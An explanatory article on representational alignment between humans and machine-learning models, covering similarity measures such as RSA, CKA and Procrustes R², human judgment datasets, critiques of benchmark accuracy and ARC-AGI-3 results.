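# Representational alignment between humans and machine-learning models, and why it differs from benchmark accuracy

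## What representational alignment is and how it is measured

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as people, animals or computer models, internally organise the same set of items in the same way. In machine learning, the pair of most interest is usually a neural network and a human. For example, researchers might test whether the network places a dog closer to a fish than to a truck, as people do. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces interest in such comparisons to John Locke, who considered whether two people could find out that they perceive colours differently. Psychologists have mapped which things people find similar since the 1960s, and neuroscientists later adapted the idea to compare brains with one another and with models.

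Machine-learning researchers more often judge a model by its benchmark accuracy, the share of items in a fixed test set on which the model's answer matches the label counted as correct. A model that scores as well as people is human-level, but it is human-like only if it shows the same pattern of answers, errors and uncertainty as people. Behavioural alignment is the degree to which two systems give the same outputs, including the same errors and uncertainty. One measure of it is error consistency, the agreement between two systems on which items they get right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

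A system's outputs are only partial evidence of how it works internally. Two systems that answer differently must differ internally, either in their representations or in the step that turns a representation into an answer, but systems may still work differently when all their answers match. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare this to quicksort and bubblesort, which sort a list by quite different steps but return the same result. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, add that two models may agree on a test set because its items are easy, then disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

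The case for studying alignment in its own right rests on four testable claims. The first is that accuracy does not determine alignment. The second is that alignment predicts several abilities, such as learning a new category from a few labelled examples (few-shot learning) or coping with data that differ from the training data (distribution shift). The third is that raising a model's alignment improves the model. The fourth is that researchers can measure alignment validly, which they must do to test the other three.

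### Representations in networks and in people

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer contains many units, and each unit produces a number called its activation. Given a photograph of a dog, a layer of 1,000 units produces a list of 1,000 numbers, or vector, which is the layer's representation of the photograph. For a set of inputs, Klabunde and colleagues define the representation as a table with one row per input and one column per unit. Each layer has its own table, so measuring a model's alignment requires choosing a layer.

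Each row is also a point in a space with one axis per unit. The individual coordinates mean little, because the numbering of the units is arbitrary and two networks may encode the same distinction in different units. Renumbering the units does not change the distances between the points. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, describe a representation by the matrix of distances between all pairs of points. An embedding is a placement of items as points in a space so that similar items lie close together.

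Researchers cannot read out a person's representation in full, so they infer it, traditionally from similarity judgments. People rate pairs of items or arrange pictures in space according to similarity. *MM-MDS* (Hout, Goldinger and Brady, 2014) used the arrangement method for 240 object categories. Multidimensional scaling then looks for a low-dimensional map that places items closer together the more similar people judged them to be. Rating every pair becomes impractical for large collections because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items.

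In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the least similar one, instead of rating similarity with a number. Random guessing would match any given answer 33.3% of the time. The third item affects how similar the other two seem. A dog and a fish seem similar next to a truck, but less so next to a wolf. In an equivalent version of the task, one item is the reference, and the participant picks which of the other two is more like it. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used this version with language models in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. This let them build an embedding for a model from its answers, much as one would for a person, without choosing which layer to read.

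Brain recordings are the human data most similar to a model's table of activations. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes of tissue called voxels. Electrodes record from neurons directly. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, with much finer timing than fMRI. Each stimulus yields a list of response strengths, one per voxel or sensor. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) treats that list as the brain region's representation of the stimulus, though it is a noisy and partial one.

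### A common scheme for alignment studies

Cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning developed these methods with limited contact, and each field rediscovered things the others knew. Muttenthaler and colleagues propose a shared description to cure this. Nearly every study, on their account, has five parts that the researcher controls: a dataset, two systems, measurements of each system, embeddings built from the measurements, and an alignment function that compares the embeddings and returns a single number. For stimuli $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and systems $f$ and $g$,

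$$\text{score} = \delta\big(\varphi(\mu(f(s_1),\dots,f(s_n))),\; \chi(\nu(g(s_1),\dots,g(s_n)))\big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ stand for the measurements, $\varphi$ and $\chi$ for the embedding steps, and $\delta$ for the alignment function.

Their worked example is a 2008 experiment by Kriegeskorte and colleagues. The dataset was a set of pictures of common objects, and the systems were macaque monkeys and humans. The measurements came from the inferotemporal cortex in both species, recorded with electrodes in the monkeys and fMRI in the humans. For the embedding step, the researchers computed how strongly the responses to each pair of pictures differed, which produced one table per species. The alignment function was the correlation between the two tables. It showed that the two species' representations were aligned, even though no electrode corresponds to any voxel. The score depends on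 every step of this process, so a low score may come from a noisy scanner, an odd choice of pictures, or a real difference between the systems.

Studies of representational alignment have one of three aims. Measuring leaves both systems unchanged and reports a score. Bridging maps the two representations into a shared space, as when neuroscientists map several people's fMRI responses into a single space so that they can pool the data. Increasing alignment changes at least one of the systems. One method is to freeze the network and learn a transformation, often a linear one, on top of its representation. This takes less computation than fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on new data or a new objective. Both methods have to be tested on data not used for fitting, because a flexible enough transformation can probably map one high-dimensional set of points onto almost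 any other.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their tables of pairwise dissimilarities. The researcher first computes, within each system separately, how different the responses to items $i$ and $j$ are. One popular choice is the correlation distance, 1 minus the correlation between the two response vectors; the ordinary Euclidean distance is another. The researcher then correlates the two lists of dissimilarities across all pairs of items:

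$$d_{ij} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}(x_i, x_j), \qquad \mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho\big(\{d^X_{ij}\}_{i<j},\, \{d^Y_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big).$$

This procedure compares dissimilarities, so it doesn't need a mapping from voxels to network units. Comparing responses directly would require one, and according to *Representational geometry*, such a mapping is hard to establish and generally requires a separate set of experimental data. Dissimilarities can also come from behaviour, for instance from how often people confuse two objects or how long they take to tell them apart.

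Nili and colleagues recommend that $\rho$ be a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the dissimilarities. They reason that a brain scanner may distort distances non-linearly, so a model of the brain should only have to predict which pairs are further apart.

In an invented example of the calculation, two models each see pictures of a dog, a fish, a truck and a boat, and both name all four correctly, so their accuracy is equal. The four objects form six pairs, which the table ranks from most alike (1) to least alike (6).

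| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| truck–boat | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| dog–fish | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| fish–boat | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| dog–truck | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| dog–boat | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| fish–truck | 6 | 6 | 6 |

People group the vehicles together and the animals together. Model A does the same but swaps the order of the two closest pairs. Model B groups the pictures by background, water or land. Spearman's rank correlation for six pairs is $1 - 6\sum d^2/210$, where $d$ is the difference between a pair's rank for people and its rank for the model. The squared differences add up to 2 for model A and 16 for model B, which gives correlations of 0.94 and 0.54.

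The odd-one-out task separates the models more sharply. Out of dog, fish and boat, people and model A pick the boat, because dog and fish are the closest pair. Model B picks the dog, because it treats fish and boat as the closest pair. On each of the other three triples that the four objects allow, model A also agrees with people and model B does not. Model B therefore makes none of the same choices as people, despite a moderate correlation of 0.54. That correlation comes from the two least similar pairs, on which people and both models agree, but which never decide an odd-one-out choice.

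The changes that leave an RSA score the same depend on the dissimilarity measure. With Euclidean distance, shifting, rotating, mirroring or uniformly enlarging the whole cloud of points does not affect the score. If the score is a rank correlation, neither does any distortion that keeps the distances in the same order. With correlation distance, a rotation can change the score, because the calculation subtracts each response's average over units, which depends on the axes.

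### Centred kernel alignment and Procrustes R²

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from similarities instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two tables of activations for the same items, after subtracting each column's mean. The products $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ then list how similar each system makes every pair of items, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two matrices:

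$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. This is the linear version, the most common one. Other versions use other definitions of similarity or other estimators of the same quantity, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that the choice of estimator can change the result a good deal.

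Procrustes R² works on the embeddings themselves. It is the share of variance in one embedding that another explains after the best shift, rotation and rescaling. For a human embedding $H$ and a model embedding $M$ with the same number of dimensions,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_{s,Q,t}\lVert H - (sMQ + \mathbf{1}t^\top)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H - \bar H\rVert_F^2}.$$

Here $s$ is a single scaling factor, $Q$ a rotation or reflection, $t$ a shift and $\bar H$ the average position of the human points. The numerator is the squared distance left between matching items after the best fit. Studdiford and colleagues use $R^2$ as their main measure. For centred tables, the minimum has a closed form, which gives $R^2 = \lVert M^\top H\rVert_*^2 / (\lVert M\rVert_F^2\lVert H\rVert_F^2)$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal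 directions.

CKA and Procrustes R² stay the same when a set of points is shifted, rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled. Both change when the points are stretched along only one axis. Papers sometimes describe this imprecisely. Studdiford and colleagues, for example, call CKA "invariant to linear transformations", but stretching along one axis is a linear transformation and it changes CKA.

Kornblith and colleagues left that sensitivity in on purpose. An older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds the weighted combinations of units in each system that correlate best, and its score doesn't change under any invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this property gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many units as items. Some networks have layers that wide. They also argued that a measure that ignores stretching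 discards something networks share, because a network learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks trained from different random starting points end up with similar main directions of variation. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) mentions a related doubt about ignoring invertible linear maps, since batch normalisation, a standard component of networks, applies one and changes how the network behaves.

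The invented example shows the difference if each object has two coordinates, the first for animal or vehicle and the second for land or water. In people's space the first axis counts double: dog (−2, −1), fish (−2, 1), truck (2, −1), boat (2, 1). In model B's space the second counts double: dog (−1, −2), fish (−1, 2), truck (1, −2), boat (1, 2). The distances follow the ranks in the table above, except that the pairs now tie two by two. Both spaces contain the same two distinctions with opposite emphasis, so doubling B's first coordinate and halving its second turns its space into people's.

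| Measure | Model B against people | What leaves the score unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Spearman | 0.50 | shift, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, any distortion that keeps the order of distances |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Pearson | −0.16 | shift, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |
| Linear CKA | 0.47 | shift, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |
| Procrustes R² | 0.64 | shift, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |
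| CCA | 1.00 | shift, every invertible linear map |

The product of the two tables is a diagonal matrix with entries 8 and 8, so CKA is (64 + 64)/272 and the Procrustes R² is 16²/(20 × 20). Whether B matches people depends on whether emphasis counts as part of the representation. CCA's perfect score is fair if all that matters is which distinctions someone could extract from B, but it is useless for predicting which objects B will treat as alike. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicated features can change both RSA and CKA scores even though the copies add no information. Because the measures differ in what they are sensitive to, a score of 0.5 can't be interpreted without knowing which measure produced it.

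### The noise ceiling

A score also needs a realistic maximum. People disagree with one another, and scanners are noisy, so even a perfect model of human representations would fall short of 1. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could be expected to reach, given how far people disagree with one another. (For a brain recording, the spread between repeated measurements takes the place of disagreement.)

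Nili and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds on the noise ceiling for RSA. For the upper bound, they average all participants' dissimilarity tables and correlate the average with each person's own table. This overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that person's data. For the lower bound, they correlate each person's table with the average of everyone else's, which underestimates the ceiling because the data are limited. If a model scores well below the ceiling, there is room for a better model. If a model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling itself is low, the experiment needs improving.

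### The THINGS judgments

Much of the work that compares models with people uses THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts with 26,107 photographs. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) describe the accompanying human judgments in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*.

The researchers ran the odd-one-out task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants saw three photographs, each representing one concept, and clicked on the odd one out. The instructions told them to focus on the object but did not say what should make it odd. Participants earned ten cents for every twenty choices, and the median choice took 2.8 seconds. In total, 14,025 people made about 5.5 million choices. The researchers excluded workers who answered too fast, gave suspiciously repetitive answers or reported more than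 three different ages. This removed about 15% of the data and left 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people.

That is still a tiny part of the 1.06 billion possible triples. The way round this is to fit an embedding that predicts choices, including those nobody made. The method, sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), gives each object a vector of non-negative numbers and takes the dot product of two vectors as the similarity of the two objects. For objects $i$, $j$ and $k$, the predicted probability that people choose $k$ as the odd one out is

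$$P(k \text{ odd}) = \frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j} + e^{x_i\cdot x_k} + e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}.$$

Fitting starts from 90 random dimensions. The algorithm adjusts the vectors to make the observed choices more probable, with a penalty on every non-zero weight that pushes unneeded dimensions towards zero. Because the result varies with the random start, Hebart and colleagues ran the procedure 72 times and kept the most reproducible embedding. It has 66 dimensions, and most are easy to name, such as animal-related, plant-related, green and dessert. To get the similarity of any two objects, they average the predicted probability that people would keep the pair together over all 1,852 possible third objects. This gives a complete human similarity table that can be used in RSA.

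The embedding predicts about 64% of choices. To estimate the highest accuracy possible, the researchers gave the same 1,000 triples to many different people and averaged the share who gave the most common answer to each. The result was about 68%, a slight overestimate because the most common answer was identified from the same responses used to calculate its share. The embedding, which was learned from judgments alone, therefore achieves nearly nine-tenths of the possible improvement over chance. Hebart and colleagues also compared the judged similarities with brain activity. In fMRI recordings of three other volunteers, the closest match was in higher visual areas, and in MEG recordings of four more, the match appeared 80 to 100 milliseconds after a picture came on.

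When the same person saw the same triple again after 16 to 20 others, the two answers agreed about 86% of the time, compared with 68% between different people. Memory may have inflated the 86%, but the gap suggests that much of the disagreement between people comes from stable individual differences rather than carelessness. Most comparisons with THINGS use a composite of judgments from thousands of people, about a list of objects drawn from American English, and a model could match that composite perfectly without matching any one person.

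## The argument for matching representations instead of scores

Language models now score highly on tests of scientific reasoning, software engineering, graphics and humour, but researchers have no thorough account of which model properties explain those scores. Studdiford and colleagues start from this gap and argue that optimising a model for benchmark accuracy alone does not make it fail in the ways people do, and that researchers should prioritise representational alignment. They expect alignment to provide "a more unified account of model capabilities". The reasoning is presumably that a model uses the same representation of a dog whether it is naming one, answering a question about one or learning a new breed from a few pictures. One comparison with people could then help explain results that would otherwise each need a separate benchmark.

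They also hope for more faithful models of the human mind and more robustly aligned AI systems. The word "aligned" can be confusing here because in AI safety it usually describes a system that does what people want, and a model with human-like representations need not do that. It could group knives, ropes and poisons exactly as people do and still give dangerous advice about them.

### Four claims and how they could fail

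Two models with equal accuracy and unequal alignment, such as the invented models A and B, are enough to show that accuracy does not determine alignment, which is the easiest claim to establish. In practice, researchers need to know how well accuracy predicts alignment across real models, and they can measure this by scoring many models on both. If accuracy predicted alignment about as well as the noise in the data allowed, nobody would need to measure alignment separately.

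The claim that alignment predicts several abilities at once is more ambitious. Studdiford and colleagues list few-shot learning, coping with distribution shift, human-like errors and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs altered slightly to make the model fail). The invented models show how alignment could help with few-shot learning. Suppose someone labels the dog as an example of a new category, "animal", and each model extends the label to the item it represents as most similar, which is the fish for model A and the truck for model B. Model A is correct here, but if the new category were "found on land", the truck would be the correct choice. So alignment should help with few-shot learning only where the new categories follow human groupings.

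A correlation between alignment and these abilities could also have another cause. More accurate models may be better at all four, so a study has to show that alignment still predicts these abilities after controlling for accuracy. Training data could also explain the correlation. Studdiford and colleagues cite work in which training on diverse, naturalistic images improved alignment, and the same variety might directly help a model with unfamiliar pictures.

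To test whether raising alignment improves models, researchers have to change a model's alignment and measure the effect. They can train one copy of a model further on human similarity judgments, give another copy the same amount of extra training on something else, and compare the two. The first copy has to do better on tasks other than the similarity judgments, because a gain on those judgments alone would show only that it had learned its training task.

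The claim that researchers can measure alignment validly would fail if equally reasonable measures ranked models differently, or if a measure gave a higher score to a model known to be less like people. There is some reason to worry, because the measures in the invented example ranged from −0.16 to 1.00 for the same model and the same people.

Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. If alignment predicted a model's other abilities but raising it had no effect on them, it would still help people choose between finished models, though not train better ones. If it predicted nothing that accuracy doesn't already predict, it would mainly interest psychologists.

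### What people answer on nine AI benchmarks

Studdiford and colleagues cite two works for their point about accuracy, but the works show different things. Fel and colleagues (2022) measured image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones had come to rely less on the parts of a picture that people use. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, mainly tested the benchmarks themselves by giving them to people.

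The researchers took seven benchmarks from the common-sense section of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They added two tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Each benchmark has one correct label per item. They drew 30 items at random from each benchmark and recruited 117 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants completed 2,685 trials, or about ten per item. In each trial, they moved a slider from 0 to 100 for every answer option instead of choosing one, then rated their confidence on a separate scale.

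On average, participants agreed with the benchmark's label on 69.7% of trials. Ying and colleagues give these figures for the BIG-Bench tasks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | views on hypothetical, political and social questions | 88% |
| Irony identification | whether a text is ironic | 73% |
| Fantasy reasoning | scenarios that break the ordinary rules of the world | 73% |
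| Dark humor detection | whether a text is meant as a dark joke | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | which actions are morally acceptable | 72% |
| Social IQA | typical social situations (chance is 33%) | 68% |
| Social support | whether a remark is supportive (chance is 50%) | 45% |

A model that matched every label on Social support would have disagreed with these participants on 55% of trials. It would have a perfect score but be less like people than a model that scored worse. For example, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is labelled unsupportive in that benchmark, but participants rated its supportiveness at 69.4 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 21.6.

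The slider ratings also include information that the labels leave out. Many ratings fell in the middle of the scale, and participants often reported high confidence in them. They were sure that a remark was only somewhat supportive, not unsure whether it was supportive at all. On some irony and fantasy items, participants split into two confident groups at opposite ends of the scale.

With about 300 trials per benchmark, the 45% figure has a margin of error of around six points either way, even if every trial were independent. Participants may therefore have agreed with the labels at about the 50% rate expected from a coin flip, rather than below it. Disagreement also doesn't always mean that the label is wrong. Participants judged the remark about "her art" without seeing the exchange it refers to, and a reader who knew that exchange might have judged the remark differently. Ying and colleagues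 warn that people's answers can vary because a question is unclear, and that benchmark designers should separate this from real differences in judgment.

They also chose benchmarks on subjective matters, where they expected human data to matter most, so the 69.7% is little evidence about tests of mathematics or programming. For the benchmarks it covers, the study shows that high accuracy is poor evidence of human-likeness, because the labels often differ from people's answers. It doesn't show that accurate models fail in inhuman ways, so Studdiford and colleagues have to rely on work like that of Fel and colleagues for that claim.

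### Behaviour or representations as the yardstick

The two groups also disagree about what should replace accuracy. Ying and colleagues use a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982, which describes any information-processing system at three levels:

- The computational level is the problem that the system solves, and why.
- The algorithmic or representational level covers the representations and the steps that it uses to solve the problem.
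- The implementational level is the physical machinery, such as neurons or chips.

A machine can be human-like at one of these levels without being so at the others. Ying and colleagues compare behaviour, which they regard as closest to the computational level. In their view, a human-like system must also reproduce how answers vary across a population. It need not be human-level, because it can share people's mistakes and uncertainty while being less accurate. They call representational alignment an important and growing area but leave it aside, so their paper supports the argument against relying on accuracy without showing that representations should be matched instead.

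In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block objected to judging systems by their behaviour, arguing that a system could produce human-like outputs without any genuine cognitive processing. Behavioural tests also reveal little about how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs, which researchers might be able to predict if they knew how the model organises its concepts.

In practice, comparing representations is closer to comparing scores than it sounds. Studdiford and colleagues build their embeddings from models' answers, so their data are behavioural too. They did this because no general method exists for finding which parts of a model carry human-like knowledge of meaning across model families. The embedding adds the constraint that a single arrangement of points has to account for thousands of answers.

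### Richer behavioural tests

Ying and colleagues make five recommendations that would bring benchmarks closer to psychology experiments. The most basic is to use people's own answers as the standard, collected from samples large enough for others to replicate the result. Many benchmarks that claim to test human-like abilities include no human data.

They also want researchers to compare a model with the whole distribution of people's answers instead of the majority's choice. One measure they suggest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they differ:

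$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

where $P(a)$ is the share of people who give answer $a$ and $Q(a)$ is the share of the model's samples that do. Suppose 60% of people call a remark supportive. A model that calls it supportive 60% of the time has a divergence of 0, and one that does so 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.31. Judged by its most common answer, each model gets the majority label right.

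Ying and colleagues also recommend recording each person's degree of belief and confidence, and argue that a large number of yes-or-no answers would not work as well. Their example is The Dress, a photograph famous because people disagreed sharply about the garment's colours. Pooling everyone's answers suggests great uncertainty, though each viewer is quite sure of what they see.

They also advise task designers to start from a theory of the ability being tested, including its parts and the behaviour each part should produce. They recommend building richer tasks and keeping the ambiguous items that benchmarks usually discard. Removing some information from a task and seeing how people's and models' answers change can show what each relies on.

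Some evidence suggests that this kind of data can improve both tests and models. Ying and colleagues cite CIFAR-10H, a 2019 dataset for which Peterson and colleagues collected many people's labels for each image in a standard test set. Classifiers trained on the full spread of labels did better on unfamiliar images and withstood adversarial attacks better than classifiers trained on the majority label. This gives some support to the claim that raising alignment improves models, although the researchers matched people's answers rather than their representations.

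### ARC-AGI-3 and what a score leaves open

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a good test of how much a score can convey, because its designers tried to measure more than success. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. An agent sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, and has to work out the objects, the rules and the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a human baseline. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline.

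When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best verified score for a frontier model was 0.51%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November, eight months after the launch, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% in the two setups.

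The two setups differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapted one to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The choice of harness can change which model scores higher. The table combines Faisal's figures for the standard setup with the highest scores in ARC Prize's *Results*.

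| Model | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also did much better when the setup kept its reasoning between moves. Zeng and colleagues tested the same model with a harness that has it write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in the standard setup, though they reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

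Even a perfect score doesn't show how a model plays, so ARC Prize studied replays of GPT-6 Astra's games. The model wrote notes to itself in its own compact algebraic shorthand, with symbols for the positions of objects and the order of planned moves. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It had surpassed people by the benchmark's measure, but using so few moves also meant it played differently from them. Replays had been just as useful for studying models that were failing. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs by two earlier models that had scored under 1%, and found three recurring kinds of error behind their results.

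It is also unclear how far success on these games carries over to other work. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed by the model's use of symbolic notes but considered how robust that ability is to be the key open question. He was also less confident about what the system could and could not do without knowing how it worked inside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wants. ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and definite goals, so a model with that weakness can still score 100% on it.

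Ying and colleagues might not object to this, because they count ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that test reasoning at the level of the best human experts, and their recommendations may not apply in the same way to those benchmarks. But that description fits ARC-AGI-3 poorly, since its baseline comes from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize did not select for puzzle skill.

The example is stronger evidence against relying on a single score than for measuring representations. Replays and notes are records of behaviour, and ARC Prize learned a lot from them without comparing representations. A study of alignment would have to test whether people and models divide the grid into the same objects and treat the same situations as alike. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, outsiders would probably have to infer this from its choices, because even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapted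 harness preserves.

### Objections to the argument

**Representations do not determine behaviour.** A model C could arrange the dog, fish, truck and boat exactly as people do, but call the dog a fish and the fish a dog in its final step. Its alignment would be perfect on every measure, but its accuracy would be 50%. Anyone choosing a model to label photographs would prefer model B, which is poorly aligned but gets every answer right. Different representations can also produce the same behaviour, as with the two sorting methods that return the same list.

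The usual reply is that alignment only has to be a useful predictor, not a guarantee. Model C is also easy to repair by correcting two names, while model B would need its concepts rearranged before it extended new ones as people do. This reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on evidence about how real models behave, and it means researchers need to report accuracy alongside alignment.

**Reproducing human errors is not a goal in theorem proving.** Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude. Whether the proof is correct does not depend on whether Claude reasons as a mathematician would. Ying and colleagues accept this point and write that reproducing human error patterns may even be counterproductive in mathematics, program synthesis or protein structure prediction.

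They reply by limiting the claim. On matters such as humour or social appropriateness, there is no standard of correctness apart from what people think, so it only makes sense to measure models against human judgments. Human-likeness is also useful in practice, because people can more easily predict a partner that reasons as they do, and researchers can use human-like models to simulate participants in a pilot study. Comparing machines with people is scientifically interesting even if nobody wants to build a human-like machine.

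Defenders of representational alignment can add that a model can share people's concepts without sharing their mistakes. It could organise shapes and numbers as people do and never make an arithmetic error. But some human groupings are unhelpful. If people place whales near fish, copying that grouping would not make a model more useful to biologists. Only experiments can settle how much this matters outside subjective tasks.

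**Someone has to choose which humans to match.** Culture, experience and values all affect people's judgments, and a majority vote discards minority views. Ying and colleagues reply that researchers should state which population they want to model, then compare the model with the full range of that population's answers. A model that called The Dress blue and black on half of its attempts and white and gold on the other half might match the population, but no individual sees it that way. They would therefore prefer a model that can simulate a particular person or group consistently, so that combining many simulated people reproduces the population's range of answers.

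This reply works less well for representations as researchers usually measure them. If two groups organised the objects in THINGS differently, the composite embedding could describe neither group. A separate embedding for each group would help, but each would need a great many judgments.

**Human tests may not be valid for machines.** Psychologists designed the Sally-Anne test to find out when children begin to understand that others can hold false beliefs. A child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. Anne then moves the marble, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Some researchers have used the test to argue that language models have a theory of mind. Ying and colleagues object that the best-known versions are probably in the models' training data, and that a model may pass them through language skill alone. False belief is also only a small part of theory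 of mind. A 2020 review by Beaudoin and colleagues found 220 tasks and measures for theory of mind.

A test can also underrate a model that has the ability but has trouble with the format. Studdiford and colleagues address this by giving models and people much the same simple task, which they call a "species-fair" comparison. The tasks were not identical, because people saw photographs while the models read the names of objects and answered the version of the question with a reference item. They report that the two versions of the question yield comparable structures. Still, instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, was among the strongest predictors of alignment in their results. It may give models more human-like concepts, or it may partly make them better at taking the test.

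Ying and colleagues recommend checking whether a test's assumptions hold for models before drawing conclusions from it. If an ability in people consists of several skills that occur together, they think researchers should check whether those skills also occur together in models. They consider it an open question whether theories built on human data apply to AI systems at all.

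## Accuracy against human visual strategies in 84 image classifiers

Studdiford and colleagues rely on *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) for evidence that accurate models can work in unhuman ways. The study compared people with 84 networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs that a network has to sort into 1,000 categories. The researchers examined each network's visual strategy, their term for which parts of a photograph matter to the network's answer and how quickly the answer improves as more of those parts become visible.

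Both parts concern how the input affects the output, so strictly speaking they don't compare representations. But the study directly tests whether networks become more human-like as they become more accurate, and the same group later extended the work to brain recordings.

### How people marked the important parts

Most of the human data came from ClickMe, an online game that Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) describe in *Learning what and where to attend*. Players saw a photograph with its category written above it and used the mouse to paint over the parts most informative for recognising the object. As they painted, a network classified the object from the painted parts alone. The round ended when the right category was among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds. Faster rounds earned more points, and high scorers won prizes. In total, 1,235 players produced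 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, or about 2.4 per image. Players mostly painted the faces of animals and the front and distinctive parts, such as wheels and cockpits, of vehicles and other objects.

ClickMe maps correlate strongly with maps from Clicktionary, an earlier game in which both players were human, described in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017). This is evidence that ClickMe players marked what helps people, rather than learning what helps the network. Linsley and colleagues also gave 120 people about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture contained an animal. People reached their best performance with 40% of the ClickMe region visible, which was 6% of the picture. A second group saw regions chosen from maps of where people look when they have no task, and needed the whole picture to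 do as well. So the marked parts are enough for people to recognise an object, though people may ordinarily use other parts too.

### Feature-importance maps from gradients

A network can't paint, so Fel and colleagues calculated its map. Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for a category when its input is the image $x$. The feature-importance map is the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels:

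$$\phi_{\text{net}}(x) = \nabla_x f(x).$$

Each entry shows how fast the score changes as one pixel changes slightly. The computation runs backwards through the network as in training, but ends at the pixels instead of the network's weights. Fel and colleagues chose this method because it works for all 84 networks without being tuned for each one.

For each image, they took Spearman's rank correlation between the two maps. They then divided the average by the agreement among people. To estimate that agreement, they split the players into two random halves 1,000 times and correlated the maps of the halves, which gave 0.66 on average:

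$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{0.66}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho\big(\phi_{\text{net}}(x_i),\,\phi_{\text{human}}(x_i)\big).$$

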